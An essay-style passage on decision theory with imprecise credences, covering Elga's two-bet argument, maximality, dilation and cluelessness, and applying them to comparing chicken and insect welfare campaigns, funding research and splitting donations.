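- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Someone offers you bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. You know from the start that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money and value every dollar equally. If you accept both, you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, so you make $5 whatever the weather. If you decline both, you make nothing.

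If your credence in rain is x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars.

| Credence in rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | −7.50 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.8 | −5.00 | 10.00 | 5 |

Bet A is worth taking at credences below 0.6, and bet B at credences above 0.4. Every credence from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a single credence always accepts at least one bet. This is because the two expected values always add up to 5, as the last column shows, so at least one of them is positive.

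Suppose your credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the range in Elga's example. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10, so for each bet, neither accepting nor declining is better at every credence in the range. Maximality therefore lets you decline A and then decline B, even though accepting both would have earned you $5 for certain. This happens because the rule is applied to each bet separately. If you faced a single choice between both bets and neither, maximality would forbid declining both, because a sure $5 is better than nothing at every credence in the range.

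A narrower range makes the possible loss smaller. In each bet, the difference between winning and losing is $25. The most you can forgo with two such bets is $25 times the width of your range, which is $17.50 for a range from 0.1 to 0.8 and $2.50 for one from 0.45 to 0.55.

### Two grants for one farm

The same thing can happen with donations. Suppose a farm keeps hens and fly larvae in one building. In the morning, a foundation offers to pay for brighter lighting, which would help ten hens and harm a hundred larvae. In the afternoon, it offers to pay for more heating, which would help 150 larvae and harm five hens. Each affected animal gains or loses the same fraction of its welfare range. The manager can accept or reject each offer, and knows in the morning that the second is coming.

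As in the chicken–insect case, a hen's range is either 4 or 40 times a larva's. If the unit is the effect on one larva, the grants have these values:

| Hen's range ÷ larva's range | Lighting | Heating | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −60 | 130 | 70 |
| 40 | 300 | −50 | 250 |

Accepting both grants does as much good as helping five hens and fifty larvae, so it is better than refusing both, whatever the ratio is. But a manager whose credence in a ratio of 40 spans the whole range from 0 to 1 can't rank either grant against refusing it, and maximality lets the manager refuse both. A manager with a single credence accepts the lighting grant if that credence is above one sixth and the heating grant if it is below about 0.72, so always accepts at least one.

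### Rules that would block the loss

Elga says that anyone who believes in imprecise credences must explain how those credences should guide action. A good rule would forbid declining both bets but still leave some choices open, and Elga argues that no rule does this acceptably.

Some decision rules, including maximality and Levi's E-admissibility, are too loose. Levi knew of the problem and replied that a person who acts on one probability in one decision need not act on the same one in another. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument beyond asking the reader to picture someone turning down a certain $5.

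Other rules for acting on imprecise credences are too strict. The midpoint rule treats a range from 0.1 to 0.8 as a credence of 0.45, so a person who follows it would accept both bets. But it also implies that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) raises a more serious problem for the rule, a case found by Sarah Moss in which a person who follows it bets in a way that no one with precise credences would.

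The remaining proposals concern more than one choice. One is that declining bet A should narrow a person's credences to those above 0.6, so that bet B becomes the only sensible choice. The farm manager who refuses the lighting would then become fairly sure that the ratio is 4, although refusing a grant gives no evidence about hens. Elga's own example is someone who becomes confident that it will rain because they put on a rain poncho.

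A person could instead keep the same beliefs but plan to accept bet B after declining bet A. Or we could say that refusing either bet is reasonable but refusing both is not. Elga answers both proposals by imagining Sally, who cares only about money, in two cases. In one, she has declined bet A and now faces bet B. In the other, she was never offered bet A. Bet B costs and pays the same in both cases, and her beliefs about the rain are the same, so it should be optional in both or in neither. A bare rule against breaking plans also seems unreasonable to Elga.

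### Foreseeing the second choice

The first successful reply came from defenders of the worst-case rule, which values each option by its lowest expected value. Elga had claimed that this rule lets a person decline both bets, but he withdrew the claim in the errata. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against his argument in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a person who follows the rule accepts at least one bet if she foresees how she will choose and remembers what she chose.

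With credences from 0.1 to 0.8, the reasoning runs backwards from the second bet:

1. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while declining it leaves you with bet A alone, whose worst case is −$5. You would accept B.
2. If you have declined A, bet B has a worst case of −$7.50, while declining it costs nothing. You would decline B.
3. The first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so you accept A.

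This doesn't rescue maximality. As Chandler shows, the rule allows a person to decline both bets even if she foresees everything that can be foreseen, because it doesn't settle what she will do about the second. Suppose she thinks it a toss-up whether she will accept bet B, and some assignment in her set treats rain as certain. On that assignment, accepting A is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.50 and declining it is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.50, so she may decline A, and later B. (Chandler's working uses the assignment on which rain is impossible, which favours accepting A by 10 to −5, but the conclusion stands.)

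Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise credences usually can't foresee their own choices, whichever rule they claim to follow. Asked whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, you may manage an answer, but a passing feeling could have led you to give the opposite one. Someone with vague views about the weather might accept a pair of bets at ten o'clock, lose the betting slips, and decline the same pair five minutes later. This instability is what made their credences look imprecise, so a reply to Elga that assumes perfectly predictable choices doesn't address people like them.

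Mahtani thinks Elga's own position is no easier to defend. If people with precise credences can still bet erratically, precise credences don't explain why nobody should decline both bets. If they can't, almost everyone is irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, almost all the time.

### Plans and permissions

Mahtani is left with the two proposals that Sally's case was meant to refute. Both can let people choose freely in general while requiring the choices within a plan or a sequence to fit together. The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a rule that all the choices in a sequence must be best on some single assignment in the set. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which choices form a sequence. Two bets a minute apart surely do, but a charity's decisions in March and June may not. Moss points out that when much time has passed and a person has genuinely changed her mind,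 declining both bets no longer seems irrational.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold the general planning view that a rational person sometimes has to carry out a plan even when it no longer serves her aims. Critics call this worshipping the plan. This objection is weaker here, because a person who has declined bet A does not prefer to refuse bet B, so her plan only settles a choice that her credences left open. Kollin and colleagues use a similar method to keep circular rankings under bracketing from leading to losses, and it would also stop the farm manager from refusing both grants. But it does not answer Sally's question, since the manager must accept the heating grant in the afternoon if he refused the lighting grant that morning, and may refuse it if he was never offered the lighting grant.

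Another response is to accept that maximality permits the loss. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that the argument assumes too much about rational sequences of choices, and that a rule may reasonably allow a person to refuse both bets, since she is always free to accept both. This reply requires little change to the theory, but it leaves no way to criticise a manager who knowingly turns down a guaranteed improvement for both hens and larvae.

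Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a kind of vagueness. One way to develop this is to treat each assignment in the set as a way of making a vague credence exact. Declining both bets is a mistake on every assignment, so it is definitely a mistake. But it is indefinite which refusal was wrong, because some assignments favour bet A and others favour bet B. It is then indefinite in both of Sally's cases whether she should accept bet B. This fits Greaves's suggestion that it can be indeterminate whether an option is permitted, but it is less helpful to someone who has declined bet A and wants to know what to do next.

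### When a look at a coin makes things worse

Imprecise credences can also make information unwelcome. Suppose a referee knows whether a hen's welfare range is 4 or 40 times a larva's. She paints over both sides of a fair coin to hide which is which, then writes the true ratio on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin and covers it with her hand. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, while your credence that the ratio is 40 runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

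The referee lifts her hand, and the coin shows 40. It has landed heads if the true ratio is 40 and tails if it is 4, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in a ratio of 40, which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If the coin had shown 4, your credence in heads would run from 0.2 to 0.9. Whichever number you see, your precise credence in heads becomes vague. This is called dilation, and the example is adapted from one by Roger White.

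Dilation can cost money. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50 on every assignment. After you look, its worst case is −$7.50 if the coin shows 40 and −$5 if it shows 4, so under the worst-case rule you would decline it either way. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking. Elga notes in the errata that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, so although it avoids the problem with his two bets, it can still lose you money. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good proved that for someone with precise credences, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

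Under maximality you may still take the bet after looking, but you may also decline it and give up the $2.50. The remedy, as with the two bets, is to compare whole plans. Betting whatever the coin shows is worth $2.50 on every probability assignment, while never betting is worth nothing.

White's own objection is about belief. If you know that your credence in heads will be spread out whichever number you see, it seems that it should be spread out already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) replies that, for each assignment in the set, the current credence in heads is the average of the possible later ones. If an assignment gives a ratio of 40 a probability of 0.8, its credence in heads moves to 0.8 if the coin shows 40 and to 0.2 if it shows 4, which average to the original 0.5. The two sets of assignments you might end up with also differ, even though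 both leave your credence in heads spread out. The number on the coin is evidence for anyone who leans one way about the ratio, and you are unsure which way to lean. This answers White fairly well, but it doesn't prevent the $2.50 loss.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding dilation by changing how credences respond to evidence or by ruling out the credal sets that dilate. The first remedy means giving up the standard way of learning from evidence, and the second could forbid the vague credences that seemed right for the ratio. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much wider range of theories allows people to rationally lose opinions as they gain evidence, so this oddity is not unique to credal sets.

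### Losses without any uncertainty

A similar argument applies to people who are sure of all the facts but have no exchange rate between hens and flies. Suppose a donor has promised money to the improved chicken campaign, which does 10% more good than the original, and can't rank either version against the insect campaign. An adviser suggests moving the money to the insect campaign, and later to the original chicken campaign, and the donor agrees both times. Neither move was to an option the donor thought worse than the one before, but the money has ended up in a campaign that is worse than the first on any view. The loss is a tenth of the original campaign's value, or between 0.047 and 0.47 of an insect campaign's value, depending on the exchange rate.

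Someone with circular preferences is in a worse position. They see each swap as an improvement and would pay for it, so an adviser could lead them round the circle again and again. The donor with incomplete preferences had no reason to make either swap and could have refused both. The donor can also protect themselves by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

The charity that lost out between March and June could have used a similar policy. Having chosen one hen over twenty flies, it should not have chosen five flies over one hen. It could have followed this policy by keeping a record of its choices, without setting an exchange rate in advance. Over time, such a record limits choices much as a rate would. If the charity later chooses thirty flies over one hen, it must treat a hen as worth between twenty and thirty flies from then on, although it picked both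 limits freely. Its early arbitrary choices then bind its later decisions, which is a drawback if the early decisions were small or a previous director made them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Bradley and Steele, argues that if Elga's argument worked, it would also prove that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. A defender of completeness might accept this result. But many people who think it silly to decline both bets also think it reasonable to have no view on whether a hen is worth twenty flies or thirty, and they can't consistently use the bets to reject imprecise beliefs while accepting incomplete values.

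### Consistent choices or precise beliefs

The two bets give a good reason not to apply maximality to one choice at a time when the next choice is already in view, but a weaker reason to have precise beliefs. Kollin and colleagues object to judging a model of belief by whether the choice rules built on it seem sensible, since beliefs should depend on evidence. Their objection goes a little too far for a donor, who wants credences mainly to act on them, but missing out on $5 is still not evidence about the weather.

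Avoiding certain losses also demands less than having one credence. If the heating grant were ten times as large, both grants together would be worth 1,240 at a ratio of 4 but −200 at a ratio of 40. Refusing both would no longer be certain to turn out worse than accepting both, yet any manager with a single credence would still accept one of them. (The gap closes if the manager can accept the lighting and toss a fair coin over the heating, because that plan has a positive expected value at either ratio.)

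The argument also does not determine which credence to have. Elga explicitly allows that several different precise credences may be rational on the same evidence. In the chicken–insect case, a donor with a credence of 0.03 in a ratio of 40 funds insects, and one with a credence of 0.5 funds chickens. Both are safe from certain losses, but either could still make the wrong choice. For example, a farm manager with a credence of 0.1 refuses the lighting and accepts the heating. If the ratio is in fact 40, this leaves the animals 50 units worse off than if he had refused both.

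## How much guidance is left, and what research could add

A donor with imprecise credences can avoid passing up sure gains by planning ahead, but may still have no answer about which campaign to fund. Critics see this lack of guidance as a fault in itself. How serious it is depends on how many choices it affects and whether research could fix it.

### Going to work or poisoning pigeons

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) consider someone choosing between going to work and spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park. Either choice could affect the very distant future in ways nobody can estimate. If the person's credal set reflects this, going to work has the higher expected value on some probability assignments and poisoning pigeons does on others. E-admissibility then permits both, and so does maximality, which permits everything E-admissibility does. Thorstad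 and Mogensen call this fault "callous liberalism".

The other rules it considers have different faults. A rule that permits only options that are best on every assignment would forbid both going to work and poisoning the pigeons. A rule that makes it indeterminate whether an option is permitted when the assignments disagree gives no verdict on the pigeons. Hurwicz's rule gives a verdict, but it uses only the highest and lowest expected values. For the distant future, these are likely to involve flourishing across the galaxy and suffering on an astronomical scale.

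DiGiovanni replies that inferring what the evidence supports from the advice we would like to receive is motivated reasoning. Kollin and colleagues made a similar point about Elga's bets. DiGiovanni also blames the lack of guidance on the goal instead of the beliefs. Under maximality, someone who wants to avoid injury should clearly use the pavement instead of wandering blindly into the road, because the pavement is safer on every plausible assignment. Maximality no longer gives clear advice when the goal is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. Even then, a person can leave the pigeons alone because cruelty is wrong.

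This is a good defence of imprecise beliefs but a weaker one of maximality, because a decision rule is meant to help people choose. If another rule settled more choices without arbitrary input, that would be a reason to prefer it. Will Aldred's announcement of the 2026 essay competition results includes the judges' accounts of two attempts at such a rule. The winning essay would rule out options that are not best on any assignment, then choose one that is uniquely best on at least one. In the chicken–insect case, this removes the joint campaign but leaves the other two options. One judge thought that being best on one assignment was weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible on another.

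The other attempt, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, replaces a yes-or-no ranking with a score. One version divides the distance between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A score of 1 or more means that the ranges do not overlap. If the donor admits every credence, then in insect units the chicken campaign is worth between 0.47 and 4.71, with a midpoint of 2.59, and the insect campaign is worth exactly 1. The score is 1.59 ÷ 2.12 = 0.75 in favour of chickens. But in chicken units it is 0.18 in favour of insects, so the guidance the score adds depends on the choice of unit.

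### Which comparisons survive

Suppose two charities offer to move the same 10,000 hens into the same barns, one for $80,000 and the other for $100,000. The hens' welfare range doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both benefits equally, and the effects on wild arthropods are the same. The cheaper offer is therefore better on every assignment, as long as the $20,000 saved can do some good.

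The comparison is harder if the cheaper charity would spend the savings on another 2,500 hens. More hens in barns means more feed. Grilo estimates that the effect on arthropods is larger than the gain to the hens, and it could be good or bad. A donor who counts this effect cannot tell whether reaching more hens is an improvement.

Comparing two different reforms for the same species also avoids the need to estimate a welfare range, but the donor may have to decide how to weigh the intensity of suffering against its duration. For example, a better slaughter method prevents a few minutes of extreme pain, while better housing prevents months of milder discomfort.

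Across species, maximality ranks two campaigns if every ratio the donor admits is on the same side of the break-even ratio. The table compares the medians published by Rethink Priorities with the break-even ratio of 8.5. These medians include doubt about sentience. The last column roughly removes that doubt by dividing each median by the mean probability of sentience in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*.

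| Insect | Chicken median ÷ insect median | Campaign favoured | Ratio if both animals are sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 4.7 | Insects | 2.5 |
| Black soldier flies | 25.5 | Chickens | 8.6 |
| Silkworms | 166 | Chickens | 15.5 |

Both ratios favour the insect campaign if the insects are bees, and the chickens if they are silkworms. For black soldier flies, the ratio falls from three times the break-even point to almost exactly that point, so rounding could decide the result. A fly median of 0.013 could have been rounded from anything between 0.0125 and 0.0135, which gives ratios from 8.9 down to 8.3.

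Even the bee and silkworm rankings depend on which ratios the donor allows. Fischer's book gives a 10% weight to the view that all sentient animals have equal welfare ranges. A donor whose credal set includes near-certainty in that view allows a ratio of about 1, so the chicken campaign no longer ranks above the silkworm campaign. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* also attributes the low insect figures partly to limited evidence, so a ratio of 166 reflects gaps in the research as well as silkworms themselves.

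A large difference in cost-effectiveness can make up for this. If the insect campaign reached only a twentieth as many insects, the break-even ratio would fall to about 0.43, and anyone sure that a chicken feels at least half as much as an insect would rank the chicken campaign first. The gap in cost-effectiveness therefore matters as much as the precision of the welfare ranges.

Low cost does not help justify a project that could be harmful. DiGiovanni's hypothetical chicken reform might reduce total suffering or increase it, depending partly on what customers eat instead. If the price fell by half, the same money could do twice as much good or twice as much harm, and we still could not rank the reform against doing nothing.

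### One standard for every cause

Mal Graham, who works on wild animal welfare, often hears that the field is hopeless because ecosystems are too complicated. Graham's example is bird collisions with windows, which may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Glass with visible patterns would prevent some of these deaths. But a bird that avoids the window probably lives only one or two years longer before dying another way, most often by predation. Nobody knows which death is worse on average, or how a change in bird numbers would affect the insects they eat.

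Graham argues that, for anyone who cares about wild animals, other causes face the same problem. Health programmes and policies on artificial intelligence also affect wild animals by changing how people use land and resources. Funders of these programmes usually consider only the intended beneficiaries, which Graham calls "spotlighting". For example, a funder may study a health programme's effects on people in Malawi but not on insects there. If that is acceptable, another funder can judge patterned glass only by its effects on birds, and it looks like a good project. Otherwise, the health programme needs a better justification too.

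The same test applies to three other ways of dealing with side effects:

- Setting aside the effects one cannot judge, as bracketing does, would help a bird project as much as a health project.
- Assigning a precise probability to every effect would let both go ahead, but Graham worries about volatility. When the total is close to zero, a small new finding can reverse it, and a movement can't endorse patterned glass one month and oppose it the next.
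- Funding only projects that leave wild populations unchanged would rule out most health programmes, but would allow a project that stuns wild-caught fish before slaughter.

Graham does not endorse any of these approaches. The argument is about consistency, so one could accept it and conclude either that all these causes are justified or that none is. It also does not apply to someone who gives wild animals no weight.

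The same standard can lead to different verdicts on different campaigns. Graham suggests that cage-free campaigns might not affect wild animals if they do not change how much land farms use. Grilo's estimate suggests that they do change it, whereas a new slaughter method hardly affects feed. A donor who rejects an insect campaign because too little is known about insects should therefore ask whether the same objection applies to the insects in the chickens' feed crops.

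### One donor's procedure

*How One Clueless Layman Makes Decisions in Animal Welfare* describes how its author, who writes as Jo, makes decisions despite severe uncertainty. Jo works in animal welfare research and has to choose which grants to recommend, where to donate and which jobs to take. Before making some unusually important decisions, Jo spent about thirty hours designing a procedure, mainly to treat all the options consistently.

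For each project, Jo gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of every input, and counts a side effect only if there is good evidence for its direction. The author also reduces the expected benefit by 12% for each year of delay over the next five years, in the belief that artificial intelligence will change the world too much for past experience to be a reliable guide. Jo then runs four simulations, combining two assumptions about pain with two about animals:

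- Either extreme pain outweighs everything else, or it counts ten times as much as disabling pain.
- Either all animals can suffer significantly, or only vertebrates can.

Jo supports a project if it looks very good in at least one simulation and is not likely to be very harmful in any other. In the chicken–insect case, the chicken campaign would be better in simulations where only vertebrates can suffer significantly, and the insect campaign could be better in the others, so Jo could support both. Jo finds that changing the chance of success or the number of animals rarely changes the recommendations much. They depend far more on the weight given to intense pain and on which animals can suffer.

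The procedure still requires someone to decide what "very good" means and how many simulations to run (here, four). Jo admits that the bar for evidence is vague and that the procedure gives little help with choosing a job, since a person can't take two jobs as easily as fund two charities. But the simulations make it clear which assumption a recommendation depends on, which a single average would hide.

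Jo also wants to keep the number of inputs low, and Thorstad and Mogensen give a general reason for doing so. If a statistician is predicting how many miles a car will last, the make and model help, but adding the driver's weight tends to make the predictions worse, because the formula starts to fit chance patterns in the data. They suggest that, for the same reason, people can sometimes make better decisions by leaving out remote effects. This is only an analogy for animals, because there is no record of outcomes to fit. The effect of a broiler reform on arthropods could also be far larger than the gain to the broilers, whereas a driver's weight hardly affects how long a car lasts.

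### What the true ratio would be worth

A donor who could learn the true ratio between the two welfare ranges before giving would fund insects if it is 4 and chickens if it is 40. The value of that information is the expected value of choosing after learning the ratio, minus the expected value of the better campaign now. Let q be the credence in a ratio of 40. In insect units, learning first is worth

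(1 − q) × 1 + q × 4.71 = 1 + 3.71q.

| Credence in a ratio of 40 | Best choice now | Its expected value | Expected value after learning the ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Insects | 1 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 1/8 | Either | 1 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | Chickens | 2.59 | 2.85 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | Chickens | 4.28 | 4.34 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Chickens | 4.71 | 4.71 | 0 |

The gain is largest when the campaigns have equal expected value, because the donor is then most likely to be making a large mistake. At a credence of 0 or 1, the donor is already certain and has nothing to learn. In chicken units, the largest gain is also 0.46, but as a fraction of a chicken campaign, and it occurs at a credence of 0.59.

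A donor with imprecise credences therefore also has a range of values for the information. If the credal set runs from 0 to 1, the gain from the information runs from 0 to 0.46, and a study that costs anything is unranked against giving now. If the set runs from 0.05 to 0.5, the two campaigns are still unranked, but the gain is at least 0.19 on every assignment in the set. Spending 9% of the budget on learning the ratio and the rest on the better campaign then does better on every assignment than funding either campaign immediately. So under maximality, a donor can have reason to fund research first even when the two campaigns are unranked.

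For a donor with $500, 9% is $45, which would not pay for much research, though one study could serve thousands of small donors. For a donor with a billion dollars, 9% is $90 million. This fits *Heuristics for clueless agents*, which recommends that someone with a billion dollars gather substantial evidence and that someone with $500 hand the decision to a larger organisation if possible. The paper also warns that gathering evidence is itself an action with remote effects that nobody can estimate, so a donor who counts all such effects has the same trouble ranking research as ranking campaigns.

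### Which research could change the choice

No study will reveal the true ratio. A realistic study might move the donor's credence a little, which is useful only if it changes the decision. Lewis's idea of a fragile credence helps show when it would. If a month of reading will move a credence of 0.5 to either 0.3 or 0.7, the donor will fund chickens in both cases, so the reading is worth nothing. If it will move a credence of one eighth to either 0.05 or 0.2, the donor will fund insects in the first case and chickens in the second, for an expected gain of 0.16.

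Research has to do more to settle a choice when credences are imprecise. A study that narrowed the set from 0–1 to 0–0.5 would still leave the campaigns unranked, while one that removed only the credences below one eighth would settle the choice. Michael St. Jules concludes that people with imprecise credences should be more pessimistic about the value of further research comparing welfare ranges or probabilities of sentience. He still thinks some of it is worth doing, especially research that explores neglected possibilities or could nearly rule out extreme hypotheses, such as the view that welfare ranges are almost the same in all animals. In practice he leaves out nematodes and simpler creatures, partly because he doubts that many tiny harms can add up to a great one. He would reconsider if researchers found that these creatures have some of the sophisticated abilities seen in fruit flies.

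A comment on Jo's account recommends the opposite priority, funding whatever would reduce the largest uncertainties. Jo doubts that research can do much about the weights for species and pain, and illustrates this with a programme that costs $50 million a year for thirty years and has a negligible chance of success. The commenter replies that progress is gradual, and that the first $15,000 should provide more than its proportional share of the answer, one hundred-thousandth. That is a sensible assumption if evidence can bring us closer to an answer. But in the acuity problem, more evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, because it fits both a wide and a narrow welfare range.

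Jo considers effects on land use and the economy much easier to study. The costs of the campaigns and the number of animals they reach, which determine the break-even ratio, are also much easier to study. If better data showed that the chicken campaign did more than 2.125 times as much good as the donor had assumed, it would rank first at both 4 and 40. Research on campaigns may therefore settle the choice even if nobody learns anything new about what insects feel.

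*The learning trap*, an essay the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the same competition, uses a simulation to argue that acting is also a way to learn. The donors in it choose repeatedly among ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth nothing. They get a noisy report on each project they choose. Over 500 rounds, a donor with precise credences earned about 661 units. A donor with imprecise credences who picked at random among the permitted options earned about 670, which is statistically the same. A third donor, with the same imprecise credences, took the safe option unless a project was better on every probability assignment. In 300 runs, this donor never chose a project, and so learned nothing and earned nothing.

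Maximality does not require doing nothing when options are unranked, and the result favours it over that habit. DiGiovanni, replying to the essay, points out that he never recommended inaction. He adds that it is much easier to learn of some new considerations than of all those that could reverse a verdict. In a second simulation, where the donors got no feedback, acting on a precise guess did no better than tossing a coin.

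The chicken–insect case is a mixture of the two simulations. Funding the insect campaign for a year would show what it costs, whether farmers comply and how many larvae die, but not how much a larva feels. A donor could therefore become more certain about the break-even ratio without learning whether the true ratio is above or below it.

### Dividing the money

If neither campaign ranks above the other, a donor might give to both. St. Jules thinks this may be reasonable for people whose moral views have no common scale, and Jo's procedure also leads naturally to a mixed portfolio. If the money is perfectly divisible and each dollar does as much good as the last, an even split falls short of giving everything to the better campaign by 0.26 if the ratio is 4 and by 1.85 if it is 40. Giving seven eighths of the money to chickens minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls, making both 0.46.

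But this calculation uses insect units. In chicken units, the same reasoning gives 41% to chickens and 59% to insects. Dividing the money limits the size of a mistake, but the donor has to choose a unit before deciding how to divide it.

The case for dividing the money is stronger when each campaign has diminishing returns. Suppose half the budget achieves 65% of what the whole budget would, because each campaign starts with the easiest farms. If the full insect campaign is worth 1, an even split is worth 0.65 plus 0.65 times the value of the full chicken campaign. The split then has a higher expected value than either campaign alone at any credence in a ratio of 40 between about 0.02 and 0.33. A donor whose credal set runs from 0.05 to 0.3 can't rank the two campaigns against each other but can rank the split above both.

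This applies to a foundation that pays for most of a campaign. A donor with $500 rarely exhausts the easy farms, so their returns are nearly constant and the split loses its advantage. A small donor would do better to ask how much others already give to each species, since those combined gifts lower the returns.
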